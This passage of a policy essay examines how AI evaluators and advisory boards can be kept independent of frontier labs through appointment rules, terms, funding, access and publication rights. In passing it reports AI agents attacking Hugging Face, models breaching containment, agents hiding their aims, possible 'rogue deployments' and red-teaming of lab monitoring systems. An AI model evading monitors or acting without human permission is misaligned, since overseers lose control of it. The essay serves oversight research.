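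- Apollo won't take payment that depends on the result.
- It won't accept other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Anyone with a financial interest in a company has to stay out of that company's evaluation.

These rules stop a lab from buying a particular result, but Apollo may still hope for the next contract. The pollution auditors in Gujarat, whom the factories also chose and paid, had the same problem. METR's approach avoids it but relies on donors willing to give tens of millions of dollars, and there may not be enough of them to support a dozen organizations like it. Apollo became a public benefit corporation in 2026, so it can also raise money from investors, who will presumably want it to have customers.

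Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial part, but operational independence is hard for any embedded evaluator, who uses the lab's desk, laptop and models.

### Friends, former colleagues and dismissed researchers

Gyges's main objection to METR is its staff's personal ties to people at the labs. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated someone at the client, would have to withdraw from the audit.

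The field is small, and people have long moved between its organizations. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, later became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. None of this shows that METR has been lenient, and its May review of Anthropic is evidence that it hasn't. But disclosure only tells readers that a friendship exists, and a stricter rule would keep METR staff with close friends or partners at Anthropic off METR's Anthropic team. This should be possible now that METR has the money to hire more people.

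The prospect of a job at the lab can also compromise an evaluator's independence. A lab can pay several times what a nonprofit does, and an evaluator who has spent six months in its offices is an obvious recruit. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period normally makes people wait before moving between an evaluation organization and the company it evaluates. A long enough wait would make a job offer much less useful as a reward for a mild report.

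Employees who talk to evaluators can lose their jobs as well. OpenAI dismissed three researchers it accused of sharing information with METR, which they deny. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the evidence. But the dismissals affect other staff whoever is right. An OpenAI engineer who notices something worrying and isn't on the approved list now has to ask the company's permission before discussing it properly with Apollo, and knows that three colleagues were dismissed for allegedly sharing information with METR.

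## Choosing and removing advisors: what would carry over to frontier AI

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators who now work in their offices, and either company can end its arrangement. A lab that controls who gets the post and who keeps it can often get mild advice without interfering with the advisor's pay or reports. The bodies in the earlier sections differ widely in who controls appointment and removal. The table also includes a newer body, the scientific panel of independent experts, which helps the European Commission enforce the EU's AI Act.

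| Body | Who appoints | Term | Who can remove, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal judges | The president, with the Senate's consent | Life | Congress, by impeachment |
| Strasbourg judges | A parliamentary assembly, from three names per state | Nine years, once | Two-thirds of the other judges, if a judge no longer meets the conditions for office |
| US vaccine committee | The health secretary | Fixed, staggered terms | The health secretary, at will |
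| Gujarat's auditors under the new rules | A random draw | One assignment | The factory has to accept the auditor |
| Google's ATEAC | Google | The rest of 2019 | Google, with no stated grounds |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Current members, if the managers approve | Three years, up to nine in all | Members or managers, with the trustees' consent, for breaking the code of conduct |
| Anthropic's trust | Current trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | One year, renewable | Unclear, though shareholders may be able to change the trust |
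| Evaluators inside the labs | The lab | From six weeks to open-ended | The lab, by ending access |
| EU scientific panel | The Commission, after an open call | Two years, renewable | The Commission, for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality |

The vaccine committee and ATEAC each lost all their members at once, and whoever appointed them could remove them without giving a reason. The evaluators inside the labs seem to have no better protection.

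### Advisors chosen by the lab

There is a good argument for letting a lab choose its own advisor. An advisor who reads a lab's training methods could do great damage by leaking them, and engineers admit doubts more readily to someone they respect. Schuett and colleagues, in a 2023 paper on options for an AI company's ethics board, expect an outside board to need longer to get information and to understand how the company works. If a government forced an advisor on a lab, the lab could hand over every document the law required and still make sure the advisor learned little.

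Labs can also choose good advisors. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's evaluators had too little access, but still called them "Four Good Picks". Axon picked the founding members of a board that later voted against the company's drone pilot program.

The greater danger is in the next round of appointments, because once an advisory board has embarrassed a company, the company knows what kind of person to avoid. After most of its advisory board resigned, Axon set up a new council led by one of its own executive vice presidents.

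A lab has to trust its advisors to keep secrets, but they don't have to agree with it. It could keep the right to reject candidates who pose a security risk or have a conflict of interest, as long as it explains each rejection to someone outside the company who can overrule it. OpenAI already screens Transluce's staff on these grounds, but it makes the final decision itself.

### Members who choose their successors

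Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee will often be the best way to choose a board's first members, because a bad choice at the start can threaten the whole board, as it did at Google. They think a board is more independent if it fills later vacancies itself. A company that keeps the power to appoint members can gradually change the board's direction.

They wrote in April 2023, before Anthropic announced its trust, and had only a few boards to learn from. The trust has since replaced most of its original members without giving Anthropic's managers a vote.

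But a body that elects its own members can become a circle of friends, and outsiders may be unable to correct it if it neglects its work. Anthropic's trust, for example, was slow to fill its empty seat on the company's board, and nobody outside the trust is known to have had the power to fill it.

The company's first appointments can also influence the board for a long time. If a lab picks five people who share its views, they will probably elect like-minded successors. Meta's Oversight Board lets anyone suggest a candidate, which widens the search but doesn't change who decides. Reserving two seats in five for people chosen by an outside body, such as a national academy, would do more to limit the company's influence.

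Schuett and colleagues also raise the possibility of a central organisation that oversees the ethics boards of several companies. This organisation would be responsible for noticing when a board is idle, but someone would have to appoint the overseers.

### The EU's scientific panel and other public appointments

A government or an international body can appoint advisors the lab would never have picked. In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a critical assessment of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had no say in who wrote it. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

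The EU's panel can also trigger an official inquiry. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the European Commission selects up to 60 experts through an open call. While they serve, they can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

The panel can send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are full. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to close the alert or act on it, for example by demanding documents or testing the model. The expert leading a task can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a company if a third of the members support the request. The AI Office can refuse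 if it thinks the request is unnecessary or disproportionate.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, and its members then contributed to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. The Commission's account runs to late November and mentions no qualified alert. The Commission can fine a company for withholding information that the Commission has demanded, whereas a lab that ignores questions from its own ethics board risks bad publicity.

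The panel is less independent of the Commission than of the labs. The Commission chooses the members, decides whether to renew them, and appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. It also decides, after consulting the chair, who works on each task. Commission staff provide the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The regulation provides pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are apparently unpaid for that work. If the Commission enforced the rules leniently against a lab, perhaps to avoid a trade dispute, members who wanted another term would have a reason not to object. All the terms end at the same time, so the Commission could replace the whole panel in 2028.

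The rule on contracts also has a gap, because it covers an expert's own contracts with AI providers but doesn't mention those of the expert's employer. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, sits on the panel while six of his company's staff are working inside OpenAI. He may well stay out of any work on OpenAI, and the secretariat has a duty to manage conflicts of interest, but a clearer rule would require him to recuse himself.

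Political capture is a more serious objection to public appointment than any of these details. A government that wants its own AI companies to win a race could appoint advisors who approve everything, and a government that dislikes a company could appoint people to obstruct it. One official remade the US vaccine committee within weeks. A lab that would rather choose its own advisors than let that official choose them is not necessarily trying to escape scrutiny.

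Public bodies also consider nationality, alongside expertise and independence. At least four-fifths of the EU's experts have to be citizens of EU countries or of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and no country can have more than three. On the European Commission's list of members, 11 of the 60 come from elsewhere, including two from the United States, where most of the frontier labs are. The list is still strong, and includes Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who also co-chairs the UN panel.

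Appointment was also slow. The European Commission published *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) on 16 June 2025 and announced the panel's members almost a year later, on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

Dividing the power to appoint advisors makes capture harder. For a lab's advisory board, a national academy could draw up a list of candidates and the current members could choose from it, much as the power is split for the Strasbourg court. A hostile government would then have to control both the academy and the current members. The lab could still argue its case in another body. Under the AI Act, for example, the Scientific Panel is one of three advisory bodies, and industry is represented on another, the Advisory Forum (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

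### Assessors assigned by lot

If a model's assessor is chosen at random, neither the lab nor a politician can pick a lenient one. Random assignment was part of the reforms that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest.

Drawing assessors by lot requires an approved list, so whoever controls the list has much of the power to appoint them. The EU's AI Office has begun to discuss who should qualify. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

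The small number of assessors is a bigger problem. One competent pollution auditor can replace another, but SecureBio, Apollo and Goodfire each have a different speciality. Choosing at random among all of them would often send the wrong organisation, and there might be only one with the right skills.

Conflicts of interest shrink the list further. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, a rival owns part of OpenAI's assessor. AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but not to withdraw. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations are stricter with the experts who write their medical guidelines. Experts with ties to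 a competing manufacturer can discuss the relevant recommendations but can't vote on them.

A lab might accept a random draw more readily if it could refuse a few names, but it would presumably refuse assessors known to be severe. If three of the 12 suitable assessors on a list are severe, a draw without refusals has a 25% chance of picking one of them. If the lab removes two of the three, the chance falls to 10%. On a list of four with one severe assessor, a single refusal would reduce the chance from 25% to zero.

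For now, a lottery would work best for routine jobs that many organisations could do, such as repeating a lab's published safety tests. It would make less sense for an investigation that only two or three teams know how to run.

### Life tenure or a single term

A lab's advisors may soften their advice to keep their jobs, however they were chosen. Life tenure would remove most of that pressure, and an advisor could outlast several chief executives.

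But knowledge of AI goes out of date even faster than knowledge of law. Some advisors would keep up with the field for 30 years, but those who didn't would be hard to remove.

Life tenure also protects an advisor only while the advisory body exists. Google's council lasted nine days, DeepMind's health panel less than three years and Axon's board about four. If a lab had a one-in-six chance each year of closing its board, which is lower than these examples suggest, an appointment for life would last about six years on average. A six-year term would average about four, because some boards would close before it ended. Life tenure would therefore add only about two years of service.

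A single term of four to six years would be better than a renewable one. The best evidence for ending renewal is the 2010 reform at the European Court of Human Rights. Four years gives an advisor time to learn how a lab works and to follow several generations of models. Six years is still shorter than the terms at that court or the German constitutional court, which suits a faster-changing field. The exact length is a matter of judgment.

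The terms should start in different years. If a board has five members with five-year terms and one term ends each year, a new chief executive has to wait about three years for a majority to leave. The wait would protect the board even if the lab had some say in choosing new members.

Advisors who serve a single term still need protection from early dismissal. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never because of a member's substantive decisions. The lab should be able to file a complaint but not decide it. It would be safer to require a two-thirds vote of the other members for removal and let the accused member appeal to an outside arbitrator.

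None of this would have saved ATEAC or DeepMind's reviewers, because their parent company could close either body entirely. The lab would also have to sign a contract to keep the board for a minimum period, say ten years, and to require any company that takes over the work to do the same. The lab could still break the contract, but it would then have to defend the breach in court.

### Jobs and shares afterwards

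Advisors who can't be reappointed may start thinking about their next employer, which could be the lab. Anthropic hired one of its trustees as an executive in August 2026. Suppose a job at the lab would pay an advisor $300,000 a year more than the alternative for four years, and a mild report would raise the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points. Even if the lab has promised nothing, the mild report is worth an expected 0.1 × $300,000 × 4 = $120,000 to the advisor, which is more than a year's fee in the examples at the start.

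The EU's rules stop panel members from working for AI providers during their term but set no limit afterwards. The European Commission's call for applications (2025) required candidates to be independent when they applied and throughout their term, so someone could leave a lab in May and apply in June. Accepting former lab employees has some benefit, because they know where a lab's problems are likely to be. Miles Brundage, who was at OpenAI when he resigned from Axon's board, now sits on the EU panel.

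Bak-Coleman sees a similar weakness in AEF-1, whose employment check covers only evaluators who work for the company at the time of the evaluation. It misses people who have just left, have recently finished consulting for the company or are waiting for a job offer. Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. This comes from METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have been open about it, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No". By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

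Disclosure is enough for most past jobs, since readers can take them into account. Discussing a new job during an assessment is worse, because the advisor can still change the report to please the prospective employer. Any advisor who starts such discussions should have to leave the assessment.

A lab could also promise not to hire its advisors, or pay them as consultants, for two years after their terms end. By then, managers grateful for a mild report might have left. Lawyers would have to draft the promise carefully, because California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job.

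Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. For advisors, the ban should also cover shares in rival labs, which might rise after a harsh report, and any shares the lab gives them in the two years after they leave. Ordinary index funds could be exempt, since one lab makes up only a small part of them.

These limits would be much harder on some advisors than on others. A professor can go back to a university, but a young engineer who tests models for a living may have few well-paid options outside the labs. A one-year ban might be enough for junior staff, who don't decide what the final report concludes.

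## Money, information and publication: what would carry over to frontier AI

An advisor with a secure term and no prospect of a job at the lab can still run out of money, lose access to the lab's records or have to let the lab edit the report. The bodies described in earlier sections also differ widely on these points.

| Body | Who pays, and for how long | What it may see | Who can stop or cut its report |
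|---|---|---|---|
| US federal judges | Taxpayers, for life | Evidence that the law makes the parties produce | Nobody |
| National Academies committees | Usually the agency that wants the study, one contract at a time | Evidence heard mostly in public | The agency can cancel the study but can't edit it |
| Gujarat's auditors under the new rules | A central pool, one audit at a time | The factory's waste water and chimney gases | Nobody at the factory |
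| DeepMind Health's reviewers | DeepMind, £50,000 a year | Broad access, with no secrecy agreement | Nobody, after five working days' notice |
| Axon's AI Ethics Board | Axon, up to $15,000 a year for each member | Whatever it asked for, according to its members in 2019 | Axon could keep unannounced products secret |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust with money until 2028 | Case files, and more if Meta agrees | Meta can remove only private details |
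| OpenAI's well-being council | Unclear | What OpenAI shows it | OpenAI, since the council has no known right to publish |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors | Nearly everything Anthropic's own risk team sees | Anthropic can cut non-public information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee | A handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can cut non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

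Of these bodies, only the judges are well protected on money, information and publication. Anthropic can't affect METR's income, but it can remove most of METR's evidence from a report. The Oversight Board depends on funding that Meta can stop, although Meta can remove almost nothing from the board's decisions.

### What a permanent budget costs

A lab can give up its control over an advisor's money by handing over enough of it at the start. Suppose an advisory body costs $20 million a year, and a trust invests the lab's gift and spends 4% of it annually. The gift then has to be

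annual cost ÷ payout rate = $20 million ÷ 0.04 = $500 million

Three years of funding would cost $60 million, and a permanent budget would cost about eight times as much. Ten years would cost roughly $165 million if the investments earned 4% a year after inflation.

Even $500 million doesn't guarantee a steady budget. If the investments lost 30% of their value, a 4% payout would fall from $20 million to $14 million, and the trustees would have to dismiss staff or spend capital. A permanent fund also makes an idle body hard to close. The trust deed could let a court or a national academy, but not the lab, redirect the money.

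A lab that won't pay $500 million could instead endow the advisory body with $125 million. That would yield $5 million a year, enough for a small core staff to keep publishing through a dispute. The lab could still shrink the body by withholding other money, but it couldn't cut off the endowment income.

Irrevocable grants for a few years are more likely, but the pressure on the body grows as the money runs down. Meta's Oversight Board will face this in 2027 and 2028. A rolling grant would help. If the lab paid $60 million at the start and another $20 million at the end of each year, the body would always have between two and three years of money left. If the lab stopped paying after a harsh report, the body could still operate for at least two more years. Under a single three-year grant, a harsh report in the last six months could leave the body with almost no money.

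### Sharing the bill among labs

An industry levy like the one that funds the PCAOB, which oversees auditors in the US, stops any single company from cutting the budget. Suppose the frontier labs had to split the $20 million in proportion to their spending on computing power. A lab with 40% of that spending would pay $8 million a year, whatever the body wrote about it.

A levy has to be required by law, or at least by a contract that labs can't easily leave. If the scheme were voluntary, the lab paying $8 million could remove 40% of the budget by leaving. Whoever approves the budget gains power over the body, as the SEC has over the PCAOB. Lawmakers could limit that power by setting the budget for several years at a time, as the OECD recommends for fiscal councils.

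### Donors, and donors who own shares

A body funded by philanthropy depends on donors instead of labs. METR raised roughly $71 million in commitments in six months, which would fund a body that spends $20 million a year for about three and a half years. As an endowment, the same sum would support only $2.8 million a year, so METR will have to keep raising money.

Relying on a single large donor can put a group's independence at risk. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, lists the larger donations it receives on its *Support us* page. In October 2026 it received about $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker that had also given it $8.5 million in April 2025. There is no sign that Coefficient Giving interferes with Epoch's findings, but anyone running Epoch would think carefully before upsetting it. Publishing the amounts at least lets readers judge the risk.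 METR names many of its donors on its website but doesn't give amounts there.

Donors may also own part of the company under review. METR refuses money from employees of frontier labs, but its published summary of that rule doesn't mention shareholders. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round, and individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. METR has since criticised Anthropic sharply, so these ties don't seem to have made METR lenient.

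The conflict could still be large. A donor who owns $500 million of a lab's shares might give an evaluator $5 million a year. If a harsh report lowered the share price by 2%, the donor would lose $10 million, twice the annual gift. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so its investors could see such a loss within hours. A donor with shares in a rival would have the opposite interest.

Refusing money from everyone with a stake in AI would rule out many of the rich people who care about AI safety. An evaluator could reasonably compromise by publishing its donors' large holdings and refusing money from anyone with a large stake in a company it is currently assessing. Government funders may also prefer mild findings if they want their own country's AI industry to succeed, and METR's supporters include the UK's AI Security Institute.

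Some advisors avoid the question of payment by working unpaid. This suits a council that meets four times a year, provided its members have other jobs, though DeepMind's health reviewers stopped working unpaid after a year. It can't work for six people who spend months inside a lab unless someone other than the lab pays their salaries.

### Access as the remaining pressure

Once an advisor's income and term are safe, a lab's main threat is to withdraw access, which no donor can replace.

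METR's account of its own work is the best evidence that needing good relations with AI companies affects evaluators. For its report on February and March 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. No company could veto the report, but METR let each one leave the project silently at any point before approving the use of its information. METR wrote that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced this decision and some smaller ones, such as setting a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, trying not to invite comparisons between the companies, and in some cases leaving out an unflattering claim.

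METR says it omitted those claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it stands by its conclusions. Those conclusions were unflattering, since METR thought the companies' agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Letting companies leave silently was a more serious concession, because if the one with the worst record had left, readers would have seen a report on three companies and might never have known about the fourth.

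Access is worth some compromise because it lets evaluators find problems that nobody could find from outside. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents. In October it published results from a similar exercise at OpenAI by a METR employee and someone from the research group Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

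A contract could make access harder to withdraw:

- The lab lists the kinds of records it will share, including incident reports, failed safety tests and tests of models it uses only internally.
- It answers each request within ten working days and explains any refusal in writing, and the evaluator may publish the refusals.
- It gives six months' notice before ending access, and it can't end access in the middle of an assessment.
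- If either side leaves early, both may say so publicly.

An arbitrator would have to settle disputes quickly, because a court case could outlast the model in question. Legislation can go further. British auditors have a legal right to a company's books, and the European Commission can fine a company that refuses it access to a model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of state laws by the American think tank AEI, reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such laws can give outsiders some information without their having to ask a lab for it.

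Even an evaluator with a legal right to a lab's records may not know which records the lab has. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This material was useful, but METR could only ask about things it had some reason to suspect.

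Random checks would help evaluators find incidents that a lab has left out of its reports. Suppose a lab gives an evaluator a list of incidents but omits one in 20. If the evaluator can pick 60 incidents at random from the raw logs and look for each one on the list, the chance of finding at least one omission is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The evaluator needs access to the raw logs and someone who can recognise an incident in them, but it doesn't have to read everything. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said of Anthropic's programme that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes).

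### Publication rights, from weakest to strongest

| Right | Example | What the lab can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential advice only | METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Keep everything secret |
| Publication with the lab's consent | Some of METR's older agreements | Stop the report |
| Publication with redactions | METR's report on February and March 2026 | Remove evidence, sometimes without readers knowing |
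| The right to say what the lab redacted and whether it mattered | METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Withhold the evidence itself |
| Named dissents as well | National Academies committees | Side with the majority |
| A duty on the lab to reply by a deadline | Meta's 60 days to answer recommendations | Refuse, with reasons |

METR's terms with AI companies have improved a good deal. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and later asked people not to call that work an audit. Later agreements let it publish some evaluations if the company approved them. For the report covering February and March 2026, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication for notice rather than approval.

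The biggest improvement in the table is the right to describe redactions. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence, five reassuring and five worrying, and the lab removes four of the worrying ones. Readers see five good signs and one bad one. If the evaluator can write that its conclusion depends heavily on the missing evidence, readers at least know not to judge by the number of good and bad signs. In the report on February and March, METR noted redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admitted this was a judgment call. Marking every cut where it occurs would be better.

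This right has limits too. In its November assessment, METR wrote that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

Letting members dissent by name protects them from the advisory body's majority, which matters on a board of 12 and much less on a team of two. As on a court, dissenting is safest when members can't be reappointed. A duty to reply to the advice serves a different purpose, which is to help the advice have some effect.

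A lab can meet a deadline with an empty answer, so it should have to say whether it accepts each recommendation, what it will do and by when. The advisor should then publish its own count of the recommendations the lab has carried out, as the Oversight Board does.

### Good reasons for secrecy, and a referee

Some information should stay out of a report. If METR published a working method for evading a lab's monitors, criminals or a misbehaving model could use it. Publishing a description of how a model helps with a biological weapon would be worse. Trade secrets also deserve some protection, partly because a lab that expects to lose them will show its evaluators less.

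Outsiders can keep secrets, though no organisation is perfectly secure. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

The lab decides what counts as a secret, even though it has an interest in how the report reads. A neutral referee could decide instead. The lab would mark the passages it wants removed and explain the specific harm each would cause. The referee, a retired judge with a technical adviser whom both sides accept, would rule within ten working days. The disputed passages would stay out until then, because nobody can take back a secret after publication. The referee should receive a fixed fee for a fixed term, half from each side, so that neither can reward a favourable ruling.

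A referee reviewing the redactions in METR's November assessment might have agreed that exact figures on Anthropic's research methods would help competitors, but allowed rounded figures or ranges. The referee might instead have agreed with every redaction. Readers would have had more reason to accept the redactions if someone other than Anthropic had approved them.

Three other remedies are easier to adopt. A lab could agree to release redacted passages after 18 months unless it shows that releasing them would still be dangerous, since many trade secrets in AI lose their value quickly. The evaluator could wait a fixed period, such as 90 days, before publishing security flaws, so that the lab has time to fix them. When most of the evidence has to stay secret, a second evaluator from another organisation could read it and say publicly whether they agree with the first evaluator's conclusion.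 The lab would have to trust a few more people, but readers would no longer depend on one team's interpretation.

### Laws and bills in the United States

Labs have agreed to most of the current terms voluntarily, and several states now want to require or certify outside checks. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, a group that supports such laws, adds that the Illinois act has rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results.

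California enacted two AI laws in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. The register doesn't have to be fully running until January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, whose headline also says the laws don't audit any models yet. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the SB 813 scheme as voluntary.

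California lawmakers introduced a tougher bill, the Assure Act, in December. It would place outside safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would also let state officials halt a model's training in an emergency, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026). Placing auditors by law would answer one of Gyges's objections to METR, which is that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. But the auditors would still have a reason to please the company if it could choose and pay them.

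The Massachusetts Senate has voted to require that independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The provision is in the Senate's version of an economic development bill but not the House's. The bill was still stuck in negotiations on 3 December and will lapse if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license AI auditors. Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot scheme, according to Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification and sponsored SB 813.

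In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which has not become law. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a federal centre would license verification organisations to oversee frontier models for catastrophic risk. An organisation that found a violation or an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could go to court. Evaluators could therefore report problems to officials with legal power, but could not punish companies themselves.

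### European rules

The EU relies more on its regulator, the European Commission. But its voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. A company can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. Few evaluators are available, so the second exception could matter a great deal.

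### The dispute over mandatory audits

Supporters of outside AI audits often compare them with financial audits. The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors put their reputations at risk, citing Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. The example is only partly reassuring, because Andersen collapsed after Enron's investors had already lost their money. A danger that auditors missed in an AI model might also never become as public as a bankruptcy.

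In *Independent oversight marketplace for AI*, Fathom favours a market in which the government sets safety goals and authorises several verification organisations, and companies volunteer for certification. SB 813 began with this approach, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that certified companies would get some protection from liability. That would give labs a reason to volunteer. But a company buying legal protection would look for the organisation most likely to certify it, and as the fake medical device of 2009 showed, one lenient reviewer is enough to get approval. An analysis written for the California Assembly describes procedures in an earlier version of SB 813 for suspending auditors or removing them from the register. These would discourage leniency only if somebody repeated part of the auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

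One objection to state laws is that companies may have to satisfy many different sets of rules. The Trump administration made this argument in a December 2025 executive order, saying that the burden falls especially on start-ups. A law limited to the largest developers avoids much of that problem, but states could still demand different audits of the same model. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has himself called for national rules.

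A deeper objection is that the tests may not be good enough, in which case even an independent auditor could certify a dangerous model in good faith. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But it warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

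This is a good reason to start with audits of what labs do. An auditor can already check whether a lab ran the safety tests it promised, reported its incidents and monitored its internal models, even if nobody can yet measure precisely how dangerous those models are.
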